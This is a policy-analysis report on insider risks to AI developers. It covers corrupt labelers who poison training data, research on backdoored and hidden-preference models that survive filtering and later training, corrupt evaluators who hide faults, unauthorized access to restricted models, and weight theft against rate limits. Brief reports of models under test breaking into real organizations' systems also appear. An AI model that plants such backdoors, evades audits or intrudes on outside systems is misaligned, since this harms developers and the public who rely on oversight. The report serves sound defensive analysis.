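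An attacker can plant documents in a model's training data without bribing a labeler. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then use it to bypass the model's safeguards. An attacker would need labelers mainly to reach post-training data, which outsiders usually cannot edit.

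### Dishonest written examples

Souly and colleagues also poisoned supervised fine-tuning. They note that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that how practical this would be is less well studied. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on data in which some prompts contained a cue and were paired with harmful answers. Both models learned to give harmful answers when the cue appeared. For the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. If the same is true of commercial models, hiring more honest writers would do little to dilute a dishonest writer's examples.

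Whether the effect lasts may depend on later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Altering 90 of the 4,500 training examples of refusing harmful requests (2%) made the models give harmful answers to more than 90% of test prompts with the cue. After further training on honest comparisons, the rate fell almost to zero.

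The later training had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. When 5% of the comparisons used for the reward model were also dishonest, the backdoor returned in all but the smallest model, although the dishonest comparisons did almost nothing on their own. A developer that tested each stage separately could therefore conclude that both were safe.

To exploit this, a corrupter might have to reach and coordinate people in two different jobs, perhaps at two vendors. When Sanderson and colleagues trained with a reward model and simulated two attackers who used different cues, neither attacker had much effect. With DPO, however, dishonest comparisons alone were enough to plant the backdoor when they made up 2% of all comparisons.

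According to Sanderson and colleagues, training with automatic checks, as in mathematics and code, is essentially immune to dishonest preferences. But whoever writes the checks has influence similar to a rubric author's.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested in *Phantom Transfer* whether a developer could filter out poisoned examples. They told one model to write short answers to ordinary questions while secretly favoring a chosen country, religion or politician. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. The researchers tried 11 defenses, such as giving a filtering model a full description of the attack and having another model reword every answer, but none reliably removed the preference.

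In most of these tests, every example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. This appears to contradict Souly and colleagues. A likely explanation is that clean examples counteract a general attitude but do little to correct a backdoor, because they seldom contain the rare cue that triggers it.

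A single labeler is unlikely to supply 40% of a dataset, but someone who could change the instructions given to a model that generates synthetic data might easily supply that much. That person may be a junior engineer, which is one reason to treat synthetic data as part of the insider problem rather than a solution to it.

### How a real labeling job differs

The experimenters chose which data to alter, but a labeler usually rates whatever the vendor assigns. A labeler who receives random tasks from 20 equally common subjects would see the subject targeted for corruption in only about one task in 20. Planting a cue is even harder if the labeler cannot write the questions. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the same person wrote the question and rated the answers, with no checks for dishonesty. They suggest that giving these two tasks to different people could make the process more robust.

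The experiments also assume that a labeler is already corrupt. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned ratings for image generators, explicitly assumes that an attacker has access to the labeling workforce. These experiments show what a dishonest labeler might achieve, but they don't measure how often an attacker could find one.

Developers can filter the data before training, which should remove crude sabotage such as nonsense answers, but well-written poisoned examples are harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 honest ones and tried several detection methods. Most versions of these methods found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

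The developer can also look for tampering by testing the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political bias the least worrying kind of tampering because standard evaluations can find it fairly easily. Backdoors are harder to find. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the trained model sometimes revealed the hidden preference, but worked less well when the preference depended on a cue.

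Most of the models in these experiments are far smaller than today's commercial models. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, Rando and Tramèr found no difference between the two sizes they tested, and Fu and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The small scale of the experiments is therefore not a good reason to dismiss them, but they also don't show how many labelers it would take to corrupt a commercial model.

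### What three raters can prevent

Developers can protect against dishonest ratings by asking several people to rate the same item and accepting the majority's choice. Suppose a share q of labelers is corrupt and three labelers, picked independently, rate each item. Corrupt labelers decide an item's rating if at least two of the three are corrupt, which happens with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³.

| Corrupt share of labelers | Items controlled, one rater | Items controlled, three raters | Items controlled, five raters |
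|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

Rando and Tramèr needed 5% of comparisons to be dishonest to change the main model. With one rater per item, an attacker would have to corrupt 5% of the labelers to reach that level. With three raters per item, the share rises to about 13.5%, so in a workforce of 1,000 the attacker would have to bribe about 135 people instead of 50.

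Majority voting protects less well when the right answer is unclear. In the table, honest labelers always agree, so a lone corrupt labeler always loses the vote. If each honest labeler instead picks the better answer only 75% of the time, three honest labelers reach the wrong majority on 15.6% of items. If a corrupt labeler replaces one of them, the majority is wrong whenever either of the other two makes a mistake, which happens on 43.8% of items.

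If 1% of labelers were corrupt, the majority would be wrong on 16.5% of these difficult items, up from 15.6%. That increase of 0.9 percentage points is about 30 times the 0.03% in the table. With a single rater, the increase would be about 0.8 points. Using three raters therefore corrects many honest mistakes on difficult items but does not reduce the extra errors that corrupt labelers cause.

The protection also fails if corrupt labelers rate the same items. They could arrange this themselves, or a vendor could give each item to one team and the corrupt labelers could all belong to the same teams. In either case, 1% of labelers could control 1% of items instead of 0.03%. This is realistic because corrupt insiders often recruit their friends, as in Grigor Sargsyan's tennis ring and AT&T's call center. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing each item's three raters at random from different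 vendors, provided the vendors do not employ the same people.

If ten reviewers divide a project equally and each can overrule the labelers, one corrupt reviewer can set the final label on 10% of the items, however many labelers rated them first.

The majority rule also doesn't help with work that only one person does. If 20 chemists write all of a model's chemistry examples, each supplies 5% on average. A second chemist could check the examples, but the developer would have to pay for that chemist's time too. Developers don't always pay for several opinions even on simple comparisons. In the data that Rando and Tramèr used, published by Anthropic in 2022, a single person wrote each prompt and rated the answers to it.

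### Checks on label quality

Disagreement between labelers is weak evidence of dishonesty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that people's ratings vary with their instructions, culture, expertise and fatigue. Some people prefer detailed answers and others short ones, and labelers may favor a wrong answer because it is long or sounds confident. The book suggests fact-checking and using experts, among other remedies. These improve the data even if every labeler is honest, and an expert who checks the facts could also expose a false rating.

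*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that reward models hold up well until 30% to 40% of labelers' choices are randomly reversed. A bribed labeler's false ratings would not cancel out as random errors tend to, because they would all push in the same direction on the same subject.

*Aligning to Illusions* also found that the usual check, which measures how often the reward model agrees with people's choices, missed corrupted ratings that other statistics could detect. By examining the gaps between the reward model's scores, the researchers detected corruption of 10% of the ratings when they trained the model several times, and of 20% when they trained it once. A developer could add such tests with little extra effort, but one corrupt labeler in a large workforce would alter much less than 10% of the ratings.

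Hidden test items are meant to catch individual labelers who falsify ratings. The vendor mixes in tasks whose answers it already knows and records who gets them wrong. If 5% of tasks are hidden tests, a labeler who falsifies ten ratings has a 40% chance of falsifying at least one test, and one who falsifies 200 will almost certainly fail several. This works only if the tests look like ordinary tasks and cover the subject the corrupter cares about. Honest labelers also make mistakes, so a single wrong answer proves little, and the vendor should look for a pattern of errors on one subject. Random rechecks of ordinary work operate the same way and have been tested more thoroughly in other fields.

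Finally, developers need to know who produced each rating or example. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping records of what data went into a model and where it came from. If a vendor later catches a corrupt labeler, the developer could use them to find the affected data, remove it and retrain if necessary. Without these records, the developer might have to distrust everything the vendor supplied.

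### Contractors who broke the rules

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published two reports about the people who rate OpenAI's models. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that contractors were reading real ChatGPT users' conversations, some of which contained sensitive personal information. Hundreds of contractors rated and criticized the chatbot's responses, partly to make it flatter users less. Because these labelers could read private conversations as well as influence training, someone might have wanted to bribe them for the conversations alone.

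A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that employers had dismissed several contractors for secretly using AI to do their work. One contractor said employers had caught a great many people among thousands of workers. Another admitted using AI and showed Cox a letter ending their contract over the "authenticity" of their work. The vendor Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's sources, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

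An internal document told reviewers to look for an overall pattern of AI use instead of relying on one clue. The signs included repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and very fast work. The document banned AI-detection software as unreliable and told reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the labelers, who could then learn to hide their AI use better.

The dismissals show that these checks can catch people, but not how many they missed. Sabotage could also be harder to detect than using AI to save time. A labeler who lets a chatbot write every answer leaves signs throughout their work, while someone who falsifies a few ratings could do the rest carefully and at a normal speed.

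Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and admitted to sabotage. The contractor sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

One anonymous account cannot show how common this is, and there is no evidence that the contractor damaged a model. But the contractor was willing to spoil the data without a bribe. They may have felt no guilt about it, or even wanted to do it, so a corrupter might have had to offer very little. They were probably right that one person's votes have little effect when hundreds of people rate the same answers.

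## What could a corrupted red-teamer or outside tester do?

A labeler's rating is usually one of many, but a tester may be the only person who looks for a particular fault, and other people rely on the tester's judgments without repeating the work. Developers use test reports to decide whether to release a model, and outsiders may use published reports to decide whether to trust it.

Testers have more privacy than most referees. The referee Robert Hoyzer had to award his doubtful penalties in front of a crowd, while testers often work under confidentiality agreements on models that few people are allowed to see. However, a second tester can repeat a test on the same model as long as the developer keeps a copy, whereas a match happens only once.

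### Withheld findings, false passes and shared access

A corrupt tester could find a fault and not report it, so that someone else can exploit it after release. The tester could also sell the finding, which gives them a reason to hide it from the developer, because it loses most of its value once the developer fixes the fault.

A tester could also declare a model safe in some respect after seeing it fail or without testing it properly. The obvious person to pay for this is someone who wants the model released, perhaps someone at the developer. Choosing easy questions or stopping early might be enough, without falsifying any results. Others would struggle to tell this from ordinary poor work.

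A rival might instead pay a tester to report a false fault and delay a release. This is riskier for the tester than hiding a real fault, because the developer will probably try to reproduce a reported fault, while nobody routinely repeats tests that turned up no faults.

Finally, a tester could share access to an unreleased model. Anyone with the right login at a testing company could do this without any expertise. Journalists reported a case in 2026.

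### Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a limited group of organizations so they could secure their own systems. On April 21 Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

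An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments," according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The company had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm that the access had taken place or say who was responsible.

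The rest of the story comes from one unnamed person, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group could use the model, but weaker evidence of how it got in. The source said the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the vendor Mercor.

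Bloomberg's source also said the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the members used Mythos for harmless tasks. They reportedly avoided cyberattacks to escape notice, which suggests that monitoring had some effect on them even though it did not keep them out.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that early coverage could not identify the vendor.

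If the source is right, one tester's login and some leaked information were enough to give people Anthropic had never vetted access to a restricted model. No one has reported that weights were stolen, and the group seems to have used the model without copying it, so Anthropic or the vendor could cut off its access. No one has reported that the contractor's employee was bribed, or what that person's pay or rank was, so the case does not show anyone choosing a low-level insider to corrupt.

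David Lindner, a security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved organizations probably had access. The number is a guess, but the reasoning is sound. If 3,000 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of sharing it, independently of the others, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will. Lindner also said China must already have gained access, which is speculation.

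### The breach at Mercor

Hackers breached Mercor through compromised software, not bribery. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how they obtained the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI services. On March 27 they published two versions of LiteLLM with code that stole passwords and keys. The versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

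The hackers stole about four terabytes of data, according to court filings and their own claims. The data reportedly included Mercor's source code, a user database, recorded interviews and identity documents. It may also have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers.

AI developers also worried that the breach might have exposed how they select and label training data. Mercor's clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a single breach could reveal the methods of several competitors. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

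A breach like this could make later bribery easier, because a stolen list of contractors would remove much of the protection that vendors' secrecy provides. No one has reported that the Mercor data was used this way.

Testing organizations are also targets. In August METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, described two incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, a thief took a key that a METR researcher had left on a poorly protected personal server, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of computing on publicly available models. METR was slow to notice because its normal use is also very heavy.

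In May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it. They were apparently motivated by money and may have wanted access to frontier models. They probed METR's systems and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, although a bug had left some confidential model outputs accessible. Hackers who put this much effort into breaking in might also consider paying an insider.

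### What outside evaluators can now see

Outside testers used to work mostly on finished models, through the same kind of connection customers use. This changed in late 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organizations whose staff would assess its models.

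| Evaluator and developer | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company laptops, office space and internal tools for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems for six people over four months | OpenAI must pre-approve staff for substantive conversations and can request redactions |
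| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts for six weeks | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions and records of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

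The details of METR's work at Anthropic come from Sizov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, METR and Goodfire and argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

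Each arrangement creates new insiders. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have only 12 people between them, while thousands may have had access to Mythos Preview. But each of the 12 may learn much more than someone who can only type questions into a model, including training methods they could pass on from memory.

The main argument for accepting this risk is that testers with shallow access miss serious faults. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and that tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Excluding outsiders would also leave all the testing to employees. A corrupter can approach them too, and they may want the release to go ahead.

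Embedded evaluators may also be easier to supervise than testers at a distant contractor. Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises using devices it provides, and OpenAI screens the staff beforehand for security problems and conflicts of interest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, argues that embedding allows deeper scrutiny under stronger security controls. The reported route into Mythos, through a vendor's environment, gives this view some support. A few closely supervised evaluators on site seem a smaller risk than many remote testers with logins, and they can find more.

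Restricting evaluators' access reduces what a corrupt one could leak, but also what an honest one could discover. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

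Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could therefore keep an awkward fact out of the report by refusing to attest to it, although Apollo may publicly disclose the refusal.

Testers can also be compromised by financial ties to the company they assess, with no outsider involved. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. But according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. An experiment with independent auditors in Gujarat, India, tested a similar change in funding. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace.

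### How many testers would a corrupter need?

Suppose several teams test a model for the same dangerous fault, and each honest team has a chance d of finding it. If n teams take part and k of them are corrupt, the chance that nobody reports the fault is

(1 − d)^(n − k)

The formula assumes that the teams work independently, that honest teams report whatever they find, and that corrupt teams report nothing. With four teams, the results are:

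| Corrupt teams | Fault easy to find (d = 80%) | Moderately hard (d = 50%) | Hard (d = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 6% | 41% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 13% | 51% |
| 2 | 4% | 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A corrupter would have to bribe all four teams to be confident of hiding an easily found fault, and each offer would add to the risk that someone reports it. Four honest teams already have a 41% chance of all missing a hard-to-find fault, so bribing one of them changes the odds much less.

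The table probably overstates the protection, because outside tests overlap less than assumed. Among OpenAI's outside assessors, Apollo is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers, while Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments in several areas, including deception, laboratory work in biology and cyberattacks. If only one outside team covers an area, corrupting that team leaves only the developer's own tests as evidence.

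Different developers may also rely on the same testers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, cites a report that the testing company Irregular was involved in incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models under test attacked real systems. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. One corrupt person at a shared tester could affect several developers' models. A developer reassured by a rival's tests might also be relying on the same people.

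The number of people who read each transcript matters as well as the number of teams. Six evaluators who divide the work may each be able to hide a finding alone, but it is hard to corrupt all six if they read the same transcripts. Security rules can encourage such division. METR (2026) explained that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and that they refer to it by an animal codename even among colleagues. This limits what a corrupt employee elsewhere in METR could leak, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice an omission. Assigning at least two people to each test would let one check the other while preserving most of the secrecy.

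A corrupter may only need the tester to delay reporting a fault until after the release, because outsiders could then exploit it before the developer learns of it.

Stored records give the developer another chance to find what a tester left out, much as sound recordings exposed the tennis umpires. An innocent mistake at Irregular shows how this can work. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, machines in the test environment that should have been cut off from the internet were connected to it. Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of real organizations.

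The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, months after the first evidence was available. Spot checks would probably have missed the incidents, since a random 1% of the runs had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. To catch a tester who hides a rare failure, a developer may need software that searches every transcript. That search would not expose a tester who avoided the failure by never running the right test, so a second expert would also have to review the choice of tests.

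## Could junior technical or support staff get model weights out?

Sharing a login, as a tester reportedly did with Claude Mythos, lets outsiders use a model. Stealing the weights requires copying a very large file and getting it off the developer's network or out of the building. Some junior engineers may have enough access to do this alone, but most technicians and support staff would need help from a second person or a serious gap in the developer's security. In the three best-known cases of alleged theft or eavesdropping at AI developers, the accused were all engineers, and none of the cases is known to involve weights.

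### Where the weights are and who can reach them

During training, a program regularly saves copies of the unfinished weights so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The developer keeps the finished weights in storage and copies them to the machines that process customers' requests, which load them into chip memory. A popular model runs on many machines, sometimes in data centers that belong to another company. Researchers load more copies for testing and fine-tuning. RAND notes that customers expect a commercial model to be available online at all times, which makes it hard to isolate the machines that hold it.

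Anyone with permission to read the weights can copy them, but few people need that permission. A researcher can find out how a model answers a question by running it, without downloading it. RAND points out that most work does not require free access to the full weights, so a developer can make staff use an interface that runs approved tasks and returns only the results.

The administrators who manage the machines, storage and accounts may never need to read the weights, but those who control permissions may be able to give themselves or an accomplice access. A junior infrastructure engineer on call at night might hold such powers for a few hours to fix a failure. Help-desk staff have a less direct route, since they can only let an outsider into someone else's account.

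A data-center technician can handle the drives and servers, but a stolen drive is useless if the developer has encrypted it (scrambled its data so that reading it requires a secret key) and keeps the key elsewhere. While the model is running, the weights are readable in the chips' memory unless special hardware protects it, but unplugging a server to remove it would normally erase that memory. Cleaners and guards can enter the room, but they would need a login or a key from someone else to get the weights.

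At a well-protected developer, a low-level insider could usually supply only part of what a thief needs to steal the weights. The thief would have to risk approaching someone else for the rest.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND matches each of its five levels to a kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets |
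| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies and similar organizations |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those organizations |

Insiders appear at SL3 on the security-level scale, so a developer at SL2 should not expect to stop a determined employee. Grouping insiders with criminal gangs makes sense because an employee already has access that outsiders might need months to gain. The scale does not separate junior insiders from senior ones, and some cases are hard to classify. A technician who acts alone is an SL3 problem, but could be part of an SL4 or SL5 operation if a government supplied the plan and the money.

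The levels are based largely on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, but only two specialized in insider threats. Its scores for how easily each kind of attacker could use each method are rough averages, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The scale is a useful checklist, but nobody has measured how often a developer at a given level would stop a bribed employee.

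Outsiders know little about where developers stand on this scale. In 2024 RAND warned that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would require much more investment than companies seemed likely to make. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues were somewhat more optimistic. They created a parallel scale for protecting training methods and suggested that most leading developers might already take the measures in its first two levels. They thought developers could probably begin the third level, which introduces insider-threat programs, now, which implies that some have not finished it. Neither study graded individual companies.

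### How limits on outgoing data help

The weights of a leading model are far larger than the text it sends to customers. A developer can exploit this difference by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The time needed to send a file is

t = 8S / R

where S is the file's size in bytes, R is the speed of the connection in bits per second, and 8 is the number of bits in a byte. For two terabytes at 10 gigabits a second, t is 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, it is about 18.5 days.

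A slower transfer gives the developer more time to notice it. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 10% chance each day that someone notices a transfer in progress.

| Speed limit | Time to send two terabytes | Chance that someone notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 0.2% |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 2% |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 18% |
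| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 86% |

The 10% is only illustrative, and the table probably understates the chance of detection at high speeds, because a large, sudden transfer is easier to spot than a slow one. An alarm for large transfers therefore works well alongside a speed limit, since the alarm should catch a thief who moves the data quickly and the limit gives staff time to catch one who moves it slowly.

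The limit also raises the price of a bribe, even if pay and prison sentences stay the same. For an engineer who earns $500,000 and would lose two years' pay if caught, the expected loss of earnings would be about $2,000 for the 27-minute transfer and about $860,000 for the 18.5-day one, assuming detection always led to punishment. A bribe that covered this loss would have to be hundreds of times larger for the slower transfer.

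Ordinary use of the model can continue under a fairly strict limit on the rate of outgoing data. A limit of 10 megabits a second allows about 300,000 tokens of text each second, far more than one group of machines is likely to produce. Images and video need more capacity, and so does a company with hundreds of millions of users. The developer must set one limit for all outgoing connections together, because if ten connections each had their own limit of 10 megabits a second, someone who could use all ten could copy the weights out in less than two days.

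A limit on transfer speed protects smaller models less. At 10 megabits a second, an insider could copy out a 200-gigabyte model, a tenth of the size, in under two days. A developer that set its limit with its largest model in mind might leave its smaller ones exposed.

A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out by hand, since a two-terabyte portable drive fits in a pocket. This is the route by which technicians pose the greatest risk. Developers need to control which devices staff can connect to the machines and what they take out of the building.

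The developer also has to move weights quickly for legitimate reasons, such as opening a new data center or supplying a partner that runs the model. The staff who approve these transfers, or who can raise the limit, could let a thief bypass it. They may be quite junior, because managing network settings is routine work. Requiring a second person's approval for such changes would make bribing one employee less useful.

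A limit on outgoing data also does not prevent unauthorized use like that reported for Mythos, and it has almost no effect on the theft of trade secrets. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about six megabytes, which would take around five seconds to send at 10 megabits a second.

### Secrets that leave in conversation

Training methods are harder to contain than weights because they exist in many forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights," the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A developer's insights are in its code, documents, messages and laptops, and in the memories of researchers, executives and many other staff. They can leak through a casual conversation, a conference talk or a screen visible to a passerby.

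The study identified 44 ways an outsider could obtain insights. The experts it consulted thought that recruiting or deceiving people was highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including amateurs. Much of the risk comes from staff who don't intend to leak anything, such as an engineer who enjoys talking about work and may reveal information that an attacker would otherwise have to pay for.

Insights can be valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor that acquired a year's worth of insights could match a $100 million training run for about $35 million. The saving would depend on whether the competitor could use the insights without the people who developed them.

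A cleaner or receptionist who overhears researchers might not know which remarks matter, but they could take a photograph or make a recording and pass it to an expert without understanding it themselves. Cleaners are therefore a greater risk to research insights than to model weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information so that few people know a whole method. Their third level adds formal rules for classifying information, separation between parts of the network, and insider-threat programs. The fourth and fifth levels may involve isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, background checks to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures might need a government's help, and they would make it harder for researchers to work together.

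A developer could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. However, someone who obtains the weights can also learn some of the methods behind them.

### Linwei Ding at Google

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarizes the evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google cloud account. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files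 to his own computer.

The files concerned the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, not model weights. According to prosecutors, Ding told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A judge has since thrown out part of Ding's conviction, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge acquitted him of espionage because the evidence did not prove that he had intentionally worked with the Chinese government, but upheld the conviction for stealing trade secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

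Ding did not need much skill to take a large quantity of secrets from Google. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," but the uploads went on for almost a year, and Ding still worked at Google eight months after the last of them.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its chatbot, Grok. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files to personal storage before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and that he had sold about $7 million of xAI stock. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

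In its suit, xAI accused Li of taking trade secrets, but it did not publicly allege that he had taken Grok's weights. These were xAI's claims in a civil case, and a temporary order does not prove them. If the stock figure is right, though, poverty cannot explain what xAI accused him of.

### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, over a hidden recording device. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device on September 30 behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after someone installed it. Executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans there. Prosecutors allege that security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, though he had no authority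 to enter it.

A former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027. OpenAI dismissed him but said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*).

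The motive is in dispute. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a prosecution memo alleging that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. According to the memo, a Saudi military official also paid for Alfozan's family to fly out of the United States after his arrest. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) notes that prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. His lawyers said he had bought his own tickets to Saudi Arabia for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to return.

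On November 24 a judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was over (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026)).

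Alfozan was evidently not poor. Prosecutors cited his "significant compensation" from a decade in the technology industry, and AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he was to pay $500,000 of the bond himself. Prosecutors also say he told the member of the royal family that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, which would let him keep it after leaving. Employees with unvested stock have more to lose if they are fired, but that deterrent disappears once the stock vests.

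But whoever hid the recorder only had to be in the building and avoid attention. Entering the room did not require an engineer's pay, skills or computer permissions. A cleaner would have had a better excuse to be behind the television, so the case is a warning about facilities staff even though the accused is an engineer.

### Models that did leak

Weights have leaked in other cases. RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of leading models, citing news reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of Mistral's models.

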